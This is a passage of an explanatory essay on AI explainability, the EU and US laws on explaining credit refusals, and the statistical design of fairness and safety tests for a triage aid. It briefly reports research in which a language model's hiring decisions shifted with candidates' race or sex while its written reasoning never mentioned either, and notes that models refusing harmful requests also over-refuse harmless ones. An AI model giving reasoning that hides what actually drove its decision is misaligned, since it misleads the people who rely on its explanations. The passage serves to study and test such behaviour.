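Using this score to decide whom to send home would have endangered asthmatics, but a hospital could sensibly have used it to learn which patients were still dying despite normal treatment. The explanation is the same for both uses, so it cannot show whether relying on asthma is acceptable.

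Arcuschin and colleagues also leave that judgement to others. They use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is wrong. For example, two of Google's Gemma models approved loan applications about 3 to 4 percentage points more often when the tone was formal. A bank would struggle to defend that preference unless tone predicted repayment, but an employer hiring someone to write formal letters might have a good reason for it.

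*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) objects that a person can use an explanation to accept or reject a decision only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable. If she knows that, Robbins argues, she could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

This is too much to expect of a bank manager, who may know that race is unacceptable and income is relevant without knowing how much extra income makes up for a given amount of debt. A model can learn that trade-off from data, and the manager can still recognise a forbidden factor when she sees one.

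### Does the conclusion hold in other cases?

Karvonen and Marks found that a model can pass one fairness test and fail another that is only slightly more realistic. They gave language models résumés that differed only in signals of race or sex, and told the models not to discriminate. In a simple test, four open models showed racial differences in interview rates of about 2 points or less. The researchers then added ordinary details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture. For one model, Mistral Small, the difference rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates.

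The behavior of commercial models changed just as unpredictably. When the prompt described Meta's culture and asked for only a yes or no, three models showed racial differences of 6 to 9 points. The differences disappeared when the models had to give reasons before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black and female candidates for interview at a rate 10 to 11 percentage points higher than white and male ones. The decision changed with the demographic signal for 63 résumés, and the model's written reasoning did not acknowledge race or sex in any of them.

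A system that people can read may have the same problem. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. It used 15 pieces of data, according to the Dutch government's register of algorithms, and was a type of model designed primarily to be explainable. The model could not reject anyone by itself, but when it flagged an application, investigators could demand the applicant's bank statements and visit their home, as Lighthouse Reports explains.

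Amsterdam adjusted the model after early tests showed ethnic bias. But some biases remained in a live pilot, including one against women, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that the model was no more effective than human case workers, and the city abandoned it. Although the model's design was explainable, the city still had to find out how it treated real applicants.

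### Where explanations help

Explanations are often better at showing that a system behaved badly than that it behaved well. If a rule forbids lenders to consider race, one faithful explanation that lists race as a factor is enough to prove a violation. An investigator would have to examine many more cases to prove that a model never uses race, even through proxies.

An explanation can also show whether a decision was made for good reasons, regardless of how it turned out. A lender may have good reasons to approve a borrower who then falls ill and cannot repay. Robbins (2019) describes the opposite case, an algorithm that labels a man a dangerous criminal because of his race and happens to be right. A test based only on results would count the loan as a mistake and the label as a success.

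Karvonen and Marks provide a documented case in which technical work inside the models helped, although the models' own reasoning had not. They ran models on a separate set of invented texts about people of different races and sexes, and recorded the activations. The difference between two groups' average activations gave them a direction that represented race or sex. During the hiring test, they moved every candidate to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

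**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

Here **v** is the model's activation, **u** is the direction, with length 1, and *b* is the midpoint. If male candidates averaged 3 on this scale and female candidates averaged 1, the program would set every candidate's value to 2 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

In the four open models, this usually cut the differences in interview rates to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

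Changing the models' internal representations of race and sex changed their decisions, which is strong evidence that those representations were influencing the decisions. However, the researchers still had to compare interview rates to discover the problem and to confirm that they had reduced it.

Explanations can also help testers choose what to examine next. If an explanation suggests that a loan model relies on breaks in employment, testers might compare how the model treats parents, carers and people who have been ill. Robbins (2025) sees little ethical value in after-the-fact explanations but accepts that they can be a "hypothesis generator" for scientists. Testers can use them in the same way. The explanation need not be perfectly faithful for this purpose, because the next test can expose a false lead.

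After an incident, investigators need an account of that event. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that investigators cannot assign blame for a single decision using statistics about a system's overall performance. Sometimes the cause is easy to guess. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes how Tesla's software misclassified the full moon as an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. To diagnose subtler faults, investigators need records of what the system received and computed. AI systems don't keep these records automatically, so designers have to plan for them, as DARPA did when it asked for test ports.

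### Is opacity itself a wrong?

If outcomes reveal so much, a well-tested system might not need to be explainable. The philosopher Alex John London argued this about medical AI in 2019. As Buijsman summarises the argument, patients suffer if hospitals choose a less accurate system because it is easier to understand, and doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works either. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked.

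London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* is closer to London's position and recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, partly because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract.

Robbins (2019) argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on the system that makes it. One AI system analyzes emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detects 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and is 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins does not consider the lack of an explanation a reason to reject this system. A refused loan does require an explanation, so Robbins concludes that lenders should not use opaque models to decide on loans.

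An operator who uses the emergency system might stop listening for signs of cardiac arrest herself, so the system is not as harmless as Robbins suggests. Robbins mentions this worry in a footnote, and Buijsman collects evidence that such problems are common. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with help from an AI system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate assistant than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

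London's argument therefore needs evidence about how the people and the system work together. But explanations wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that standard explanations, such as lists of important features, have barely improved people's decisions in experiments. Explanations designed to make a particular answer easy to check have done better in a few studies.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues put more weight on accountability. They argue that society demands reasons for a decision when three conditions hold: the decision affects someone else, there is some ground to suspect an error, and people could do something about the error if they knew of it. The case of a woman refused under the employment rule could meet all three once she learned about the approval rates. They do not claim that accountability always requires reasons, since people can trust encryption because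 of mathematical proofs and an aircraft landing system because of its safety record.

Other philosophers argue that opacity can wrong people even when the outcomes are good. Imagine two lenders that make the same decisions, but only one can give its reasons. Buijsman cites two arguments against treating the lenders as equally good, even though their decisions are the same. Vredenburgh holds that people need explanations to plan, to present their case and to challenge mistakes. Lazar holds that those with power over others must exercise it legitimately, which good results alone don't ensure.

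These arguments are persuasive for loans, because a refused applicant needs to know what to dispute or change. They are weaker for a system that flags a suspicious mole, because the patient mainly needs to know whether the mole is cancerous, which a biopsy can determine.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes avoiding the dispute by using models that people can read from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. Using readable models is a good approach when the inputs are facts such as income and debt, but it is harder when they are the pixels of a photograph or the sound of a caller's voice. A readable model also makes faithfulness much easier to establish, but it can still be unfair, as the easily read five-year employment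 rule shows.

Buijsman suggests a compromise in which opaque systems support people's decisions but do not largely make them, so that people can explain the final decision without referring to the system's output. But a recruiter might sincerely cite a candidate's experience as the reason for a choice that an AI system's ranking had determined.

Each argument therefore suits some uses better than others:

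| Use | Argument that fits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting cardiac arrest on emergency calls | London and Robbins: tested reliability | Medical staff can soon check the alarm, and a delay could be fatal |
| Flagging suspicious moles | London and Robbins: tested reliability, with separate results by skin colour | A biopsy can check each flag, but Robbins notes that one such system worked poorly on dark skin |
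| Refusing loans or selecting welfare claims for investigation | Rudin: readable models, along with comparisons of outcomes | The inputs are mostly facts that the person can understand and dispute |
| Choosing whom to hire | Doshi-Velez and Kortz: reasons, which the recruiter must be able to defend | No later test can prove who the best candidate was |

A drone that looks for targets needs more than one of these approaches. Testing must show that it recognises a radar truck reliably, and the commander must give reasons for attacking the truck when people are standing beside it.

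## What explanation does the law require?

Laws in the European Union and the United States require a lender that refuses a loan to give the applicant an explanation, so that she can understand the decision and contest it if she thinks it is wrong. Engineers often produce explanations for other purposes, such as finding faults in a model. A list of Shapley values can be perfectly faithful to the model and still not show an applicant what she could dispute.

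To compare the laws, take the earlier applicant whose postcode outweighed her good income. She scored 36 points and would have scored 60 with an average postcode. Suppose the lender requires 45 points, and she could have reached that at the same address by earning €4,000 more a year.

### The EU right to "meaningful information"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation must let people ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences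 of the processing.

Credit scoring made it unclear who owed this information, because an agency often calculates the score and another company refuses the customer. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that the score counts as an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The agency then can't avoid its duties on the grounds that the other company refused the customer.

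The ruling left open how much the agency has to disclose. The Court of Justice of the EU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 2025).

### A refusal over €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell CK more than it already had.

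In October 2019, an Austrian federal court ruled for CK. The agency had sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how it had reached the score. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had done enough. The agency had told CK nothing more since the ruling, and she then went to Vienna's administrative court.

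That court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data that the agency had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value, such as an age band

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. She had good reason to check it, because the information the agency had sent her showed a very good credit standing, while the actual assessment treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

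The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what EU law required. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced. It derived this from the right to contest a decision, which people can't use effectively without knowing the reasons for it. The agency must therefore describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. It must do so concisely and in plain language, even if the calculation is complex.

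### Why an algorithm is not an explanation

The court held that simply handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, does not meet this duty, and neither does a detailed description of every step. Both may be complete, but neither is concise and intelligible enough for the person to use. If the lender sent our applicant a formula with twenty inputs, she might need a statistician to find out that her postcode had made the difference.

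More usefully, the court suggested that in a case like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For our applicant, such a counterfactual explanation could be that she would have got the loan with an average postcode.

The words "actually applied" in effect legally require the explanation to be faithful. The judgment is weaker on how anyone would verify that it is. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be broad enough for CK to check its accuracy, and the Court of Justice did not give her the expert's list of other scores. It did hold that if the actual assessment differed from the result the agency had sent her, the agency must explain the difference. CK can also check that her own data are correct, but this does not prove that the agency used them as it says.

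A data protection authority or a court may be able to check the explanation. If a company believes that an explanation would disclose trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the authority or court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't decide this in advance, so the judgment rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. An authority that receives the model could test whether the explanation predicts the model's decisions, but the judgment doesn't require this test.

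The Austrian court still had to decide the dispute itself, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). By then, more than five years had passed since CK's first victory, and a right to contest a decision is worth much less if enforcing it takes that long.

The GDPR may soon change, although the existing right still applies for now. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed a negotiating position on reforming the regulation, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The original proposal would have weakened Article 22, but *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early draft of the member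 states' text dropped that change.

### What a European lender must write

Since 20 November 2026, EU lenders have had a more specific duty (Regulation Tomorrow, *Published in OJ CCD II*, 2023). The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 18* (2023), part of the new Consumer Credit Directive, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The directive applies to lenders through the national laws that implement it.

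A lender must tell a rejected applicant about the refusal without delay, and must mention the automated processing, her right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. Our applicant's letter could read:

> We have refused your loan application. We assessed your creditworthiness by automated processing of your data. You have the right to an assessment by a member of our staff. You can contest the decision by writing to our review team at the address below. We enclose details of a debt advice service.

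This letter doesn't give the reason. The applicant has to ask for that, and the lender must then provide a clear explanation that includes the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. One reply could satisfy both the directive and the GDPR:

> We used your income, debts, payment history and postcode. Our program compares these with the records of past customers to estimate whether you will repay, and it can be wrong about an individual. You scored 36, and we lend to people who score at least 45. Your income raised your score, but your postcode lowered it more. With an average postcode you would have scored 60, and we would have approved the loan. At your present address, you would have needed to earn about €4,000 more a year to get the loan.

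The applicant can now argue that her postcode says nothing about her, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the refusal.

### Who owes what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between the provider that develops an AI system and the deployer that uses it. If a software company sells a scoring system to a bank, the company is the provider, the bank is the deployer and the applicant is an affected person. Three articles of the Act deal with what these people need to know about the system:

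| Article | Who owes the duty | Who benefits | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy and limitations |
| 14 | Provider, by design, with measures for the deployer to carry out | The people who oversee the system | The means to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
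| 86 | Deployer | Affected person | An explanation of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision |

The bank might learn from the instructions required by Article 13 that the system is less accurate for people with under a year of credit history, and that a loan officer should look again at scores between 40 and 50. The bank needs this information, and could not find out how often the system is wrong from our applicant's explanation. But the instructions would not explain why she was refused. The bank still depends on the provider for enough information to write that explanation, as the deployer guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out.

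Article 86 covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations", in the words of the *EU AI Act*. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also applies when a person makes the decision with the system's help. However, it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so lenders may rarely need it now that the Consumer Credit Directive applies. An explanation under Article 86 could read:

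> A scoring system estimated how likely you were to repay and gave you 36 points. A loan officer read the score together with your application and made the decision. We normally require 45 points, and the officer found no reason to make an exception. The main elements of the decision were your score and your postcode, which lowered the score.

Unlike the GDPR reply, this explanation includes the officer's part in the decision. If the officer approves an exception once in a thousand cases, the applicant may reasonably suspect that the decision was automated.

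### When the AI Act's duties apply

All three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed Articles 13 and 14 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These two articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

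The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, which remains in the amended text that Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces. People have formally had this right for four months.

The AI Act's explanation requirement may not yet bind anybody in practice. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules apply, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts every bank that uses a credit-scoring system today, and the exemption would continue after 2027 until the system's design changed significantly. A provider could also sell further copies of the old design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any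 case.

The opposite reading is that legislators wanted Article 86 to have some effect now, because they left it out of their list of provisions to postpone. This argument is reasonable but hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 111. An applicant who needs an explanation in December 2026 should rely on the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive rather than Article 86.

### Specific reasons in the United States

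American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Saying that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the required score is not specific enough.

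The reasons must be the ones that the lender actually used, even if their connection with credit is not obvious. The official commentary on Regulation B gives the example of the age of an applicant's car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. Our applicant's notice could therefore be very short:

> We have denied your loan application. The principal reason is your home ZIP code. Federal law prohibits creditors from discriminating against applicants on grounds such as race, sex and marital status. The agency that oversees our compliance with this law is listed below.

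Feature attribution suits this kind of notice because the lender has to rank factors and needn't describe what would have changed the result. But the ranking depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Under the commentary, a lender can use at least two methods for scoring systems. It may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. Compared with all applicants, our applicant was worse only on her postcode. People who only just passed might have had unusually good payment histories, in which case the second method could add her ordinary payment history to the list. Both notices would be lawful, although they would give different reasons for the same refusal.

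The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022, it said that a lender can't justify a missing or vague reason by arguing that its model is too complex to understand. In 2023, it added that a lender can't choose the closest item on the official sample form if that item isn't the real reason. For example, if a lender's model relied on where an applicant shops, the lender would have to state that in the notice and couldn't cite "insufficient income" instead.

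It is unclear how far the CFPB still supports the circulars, because it withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025 and has since taken a narrower view of fair lending. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it does not depend on the circulars. The CFPB's summary of the 2026 changes to Regulation B lists disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes, but not refusal notices.

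### Would the notice reveal discrimination?

An applicant who learns that her postcode counted against her has a useful clue to possible discrimination, particularly if she knows who lives in her district. But she could not learn from any of these notices how often the lender refuses people of other ethnic groups, and a woman refused under the earlier rule about breaks in employment could not learn that fewer women than men were approved under it. CK's expert came closest to a comparison by asking for other people's scores, but those would have shown little about ethnicity unless someone had recorded it.

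Discrimination law has to do this, which requires data on groups that European lenders often lack. The Consumer Credit Directive forbids lenders to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, to assess creditworthiness. The amended AI Act now lets lenders and their suppliers process such data to detect and correct bias, if no other data will do and they delete it afterwards. The Act also bars other parties from accessing the data, which could make an independent check difficult. The GDPR does not class sex as sensitive data, so a lender could compare men and women without this permission.

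For most organisations, this is permitted but not required. Providers of high-risk systems will have a duty to look for bias, but that duty has been postponed to December 2027. National equality bodies can also go through the authority that supervises a system to request the documents the Act requires. They could use these documents to investigate a pattern that no single applicant could see, but only if someone had tested for it and kept the results.

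In the United States, the comparison between groups matters much less under Regulation B, which now prohibits using a neutral factor as a proxy for a protected characteristic only if the lender does so intentionally. The CFPB justifies this change by the wording of the statutes. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* explains that courts have recognised liability for unintended effects under housing and employment statutes that contain phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect". The credit statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, which the CFPB reads as referring to the lender's intent.

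Courts may disagree, and applicants can still sue lenders directly on the older theory, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, is unchanged, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) notes. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* adds that many states still prohibit practices with discriminatory effects, and that New Jersey recently adopted rules on them.

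A notice that names the ZIP code would prove that the lender used it, but not that the lender meant to disadvantage anyone. Evidence of intent would more likely come from emails, design documents or tests that had shown the lender the effect of using the ZIP code. The federal rule may therefore give lenders a reason not to test, because a lender can hardly have intended an effect it didn't know about. Venable nevertheless advises lenders to keep testing, since those that stop could still be liable under the other laws.

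## What would a sound test of ethical behaviour look like?

American credit law may now discourage lenders from testing, but an organisation that wants to know how its system behaves can find out a lot. Suppose a hospital is considering a triage aid for its emergency department. A language model reads a patient's symptoms and recommends one of four levels: care at home, an appointment within weeks, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency treatment now. A nurse sees the recommendation and decides. These decisions are ethical as well as medical, because moving one patient forward makes others wait longer.

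*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar tool, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 short cases and presented each in 16 versions, which produced 960 responses on these four levels. ChatGPT Health gave too low a level in 52% of its responses to emergencies. The hospital could copy much of this design, but the 52% figure is based on only two medical conditions, and its own test should cover more.

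### Defining the use and the standard

The hospital first states what the aid is for and where its use ends. It might limit the aid to adults who walk in and can describe their symptoms in English, with a trained nurse making every decision. It also needs to test these limits. If someone enters a child's details, for example, the aid should not recommend a level. The public could use ChatGPT Health at any hour without a clinician involved, and it did not refuse emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore had to test emergencies, regardless of what OpenAI had intended.

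"Treat patients safely and fairly" is too vague to test. The hospital has to turn it into conditions that a tester can observe, much as DARPA asked ASIMOV's contractors to do with the Pentagon's five principles:

| Aim | Observable condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The aid does not recommend a level below the lowest safe one | At most 1 failure in 10,000 patients |
| Equal treatment | The level stays the same when only the patient's race, religion or ability to pay changes | Under-triage rates differ by less than 1 percentage point between groups |
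| Fair use of resources | The aid does not send minor complaints to emergency care | At most 10% of minor cases |
| Human control | The nurse can reject any recommendation | Every case |

These limits are invented, and neither medicine nor statistics can supply the real ones. If the hospital treats 80,000 patients a year, a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows eight dangerous recommendations a year. The hospital should fix its limits before testing, because people who have seen the results may choose limits that the aid happens to meet. For the same reason, Kaur (2026) recommends in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that safety testers register their decision criteria in advance.

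The aims of safety and fair use of resources conflict. An aid that sent everybody to emergency care would never miss an emergency, but it would fill the department with people who only had sore throats. Desai and colleagues found a similar trade-off in language models, where those that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The hospital therefore needs a separate score for each kind of error.

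### Where the right answers come from

Testers mark the aid's recommendations against reference answers, which can come from three sources:

| Source | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rules | Deciding which factors may count | They often leave several permissible options |
| Expert panel | Cases on which informed people agree | The members may share a blind spot |
| Distribution of expert opinions | Cases on which careful experts still disagree | A common opinion can be wrong or unlawful |

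The First Geneva Convention forbids military hospitals from giving one wounded soldier priority over another because of nationality. Testers can therefore mark any recommendation that changes with nationality as wrong, whatever the experts think. But they also need doctors to judge whether a particular asthma patient is in danger, because the convention doesn't settle that.

Ramaswamy and colleagues had three physicians independently assign levels of care, using clinical guidelines and their own expertise. Half of the 60 cases had one correct level, and the other half had two neighbouring levels that a doctor could reasonably choose. Accepting either level avoids penalising a system for a defensible choice but still catches dangerous ones. Only 3 of the 480 responses to the borderline cases fell below the lowest safe level. However, this scoring can hide a tendency to choose the less urgent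 level. When both urgent and emergency care were acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose urgent care 73% of the time.

All three physicians co-wrote the study, and one of them had compiled the guidelines. A larger panel from outside the research team would be more convincing, particularly if its members did not know what the system had recommended.

A poor reference answer can make a good system look bad. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, compared an older model, GPT-4o, with three sets of reference answers. With plain instructions, it agreed with 79% of the answers in an official triage handbook, 57% of the urgency levels that American nurses assigned on arrival, and 52% of the levels that experts later agreed on for Korean patients. The patients and the available information also differed, so the reference answers don't explain the whole gap.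 But nurses' first assessments contain mistakes, and a triage aid that corrected them would lose marks.

Suppose ten doctors assess a patient, and seven choose emergency care while three choose an appointment within 48 hours. A majority vote would record "emergency" and discard the disagreement. *Measuring what Matters* recommends using scoring methods that preserve such variation and describing the raters. Testers could accept both answers, or give 0.7 of a mark for emergency care and 0.3 for the appointment.

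The testers should first find out why the doctors disagreed. If three of them overlooked a blood result, the panel should correct the mistake. If those three saw the same danger as the others but worried more about crowding the department, the disagreement is about values and belongs in the reference answer. If the testers matched the aid to one doctor, as the In the Moment programme matched systems to individual medics, the test would not show how unusual that doctor was. The law still limits which opinions the testers may accept.

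### Choosing the cases

An aid that does not fail on one set of cases may still fail often on others, so the test cases have to resemble the patients the hospital will see, including those with incomplete records. Lee and colleagues deliberately kept records with missing information in one of their test sets.

A random sample would contain few emergencies, so testers should add more and report the results for them separately. Suppose emergencies make up 5% of patients and the aid misses 4% of them, while it under-triages 0.1% of everyone else. The overall rate is 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%, which looks reassuring only because most patients were never in danger.

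The ChatGPT Health test produced a similar contrast. When the researchers added findings such as blood results and vital signs to the patients' descriptions, accuracy on the clear cases rose from 55% to 78%. Without those findings, ChatGPT Health gave nearly all patients with minor complaints too high a triage level, and adding them made this error far less common. But under-triage of emergencies went from 47% to 56%, a rise that could easily have been chance. A hospital that looked only at the average might conclude that the extra information had made the tool safer for everyone.

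### Consistency tests

In a consistency test, the verdict must stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes, as in an adversarial test of moral competence. Testers can find errors this way without knowing the right answer. If the aid recommends emergency care when a patient is recorded as white, but recommends sending the same patient home when only the recorded race changes to Black, at least one recommendation is wrong.

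Lee and colleagues gave each patient 12 profiles, combining two sexes with six racial categories, and kept the medical information the same. They found differences between the sexes that were more pronounced in some racial groups, which separate tests of race and sex could have missed. They stated the test's underlying assumption that sex and race should not affect triage. It is reasonable to treat race as irrelevant in most cases. The assumption is harder to justify for sex, which can matter medically, and the researchers relied on current American triage guidelines, which give no separate rules for men and women.

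Some of the clearest inconsistencies don't involve demographic groups. Ramaswamy and colleagues described a patient who was having suicidal thoughts and had considered a method. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line message in all 16 versions of the case without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal results. Normal blood tests don't make such thoughts less dangerous, so the tool failed the consistency test.

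Language models can also give different answers to an identical question, so testers need to know how often the verdict changes when the question stays the same before they attribute a change to a particular detail. In the borderline cases, the recommended level of care shifted in 3.3% of responses without a reassuring comment from family or friends and in 13.3% with one. The comment clearly had an effect, although only about half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care. It is less clear that the comment was irrelevant, since a relative may have noticed something useful. Testers could separate an observation, such as "she has been walking around normally", from an opinion that nothing is wrong.

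A test that finds no significant difference hasn't shown equal treatment. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The data were compatible with a rate for Black patients between 8 percentage points lower and 14 points higher than the rate for white patients. The hospital's limit is 1 point, so this result neither confirms nor rules out a violation.

Consistency is also not enough, because an aid that sent every patient home would be perfectly consistent. A confirmatory test, such as lowering a patient's oxygen level, would expose that fault.

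### How many trials are enough?

Suppose that the aid fails with probability *p* and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. To show that the failure rate is below the hospital's limit of 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and they would then need about 47,000 trials in total.

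The word "independent" matters a great deal. The hospital might write 300 scenarios and generate 100 variants of each, changing names, ages and phrasing. That makes 30,000 trials, but if the aid handles one version of an asthma attack correctly, it will probably handle many of the others correctly too. The design effect measures how much information this similarity costs. If each scenario has *m* variants and the correlation between results within a scenario is ρ, then:

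- Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ
- Effective number of trials = total trials ÷ design effect

With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, and the 30,000 trials are worth about 594 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.01% to about 0.5%:

| Correlation within a scenario | Effective trials | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 2,752 | 0.11% |
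| 0.5 | 594 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 300 | 1% |

The 0.5% has an intuitive explanation. With only 300 scenarios, testers cannot rule out that the aid is prone to failure on about 1% of all scenarios. If it fails on half the variants of each of those, its overall failure rate is 0.5%. Adding variants barely helps, because even an unlimited number of them would give only as much information as 600 independent trials. To show that the aid meets the hospital's limit at this correlation, testers would need about 15,000 scenarios with 100 variants each.

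Kaur warns that putting the effective number into the rule of three gives only a rough answer. A more careful method, the beta-binomial model, lets the failure rate vary between scenarios. With the same numbers it gives a bound of about 0.2%, which is still twenty times the hospital's limit. Testers also cannot estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, so they have to assume a value or take one from an earlier version that did fail.

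Correlations of this size are realistic. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed a mathematics test with the same 250 questions in ten languages. The true standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in a score, was 1.88 times the estimate that treats all 2,500 answers as independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the true standard error was three times the corresponding estimate.

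The 52% figure for ChatGPT Health is weak for the same reason. The 64 emergency responses came from two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The tool under-triaged 28 of the 32 asthma responses but only 5 of the 32 for ketoacidosis. The researchers also tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke, and it under-triaged none of those 128 responses. Counting all six conditions together would have given a rate of 17%. The failure on asthma is serious, but nobody can estimate the rate for emergencies in general from so few conditions.

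The usual formula would put a margin of about 12 points around the 52%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points, and similar cases make the problem worse. Very large totals can also mislead. Mahmud Omar and colleagues collected more than 1.7 million outputs from nine models, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, but these came from 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each. This design is strong for finding bias because it compares versions of the same patient, but it covers only 1,000 medical situations.

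*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies the same reasoning to comparisons between models. When a study ranks only 11 to 20 models, a significance test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to do these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one harm rate given with the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials were correlated.

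### Could the test detect a bad system?

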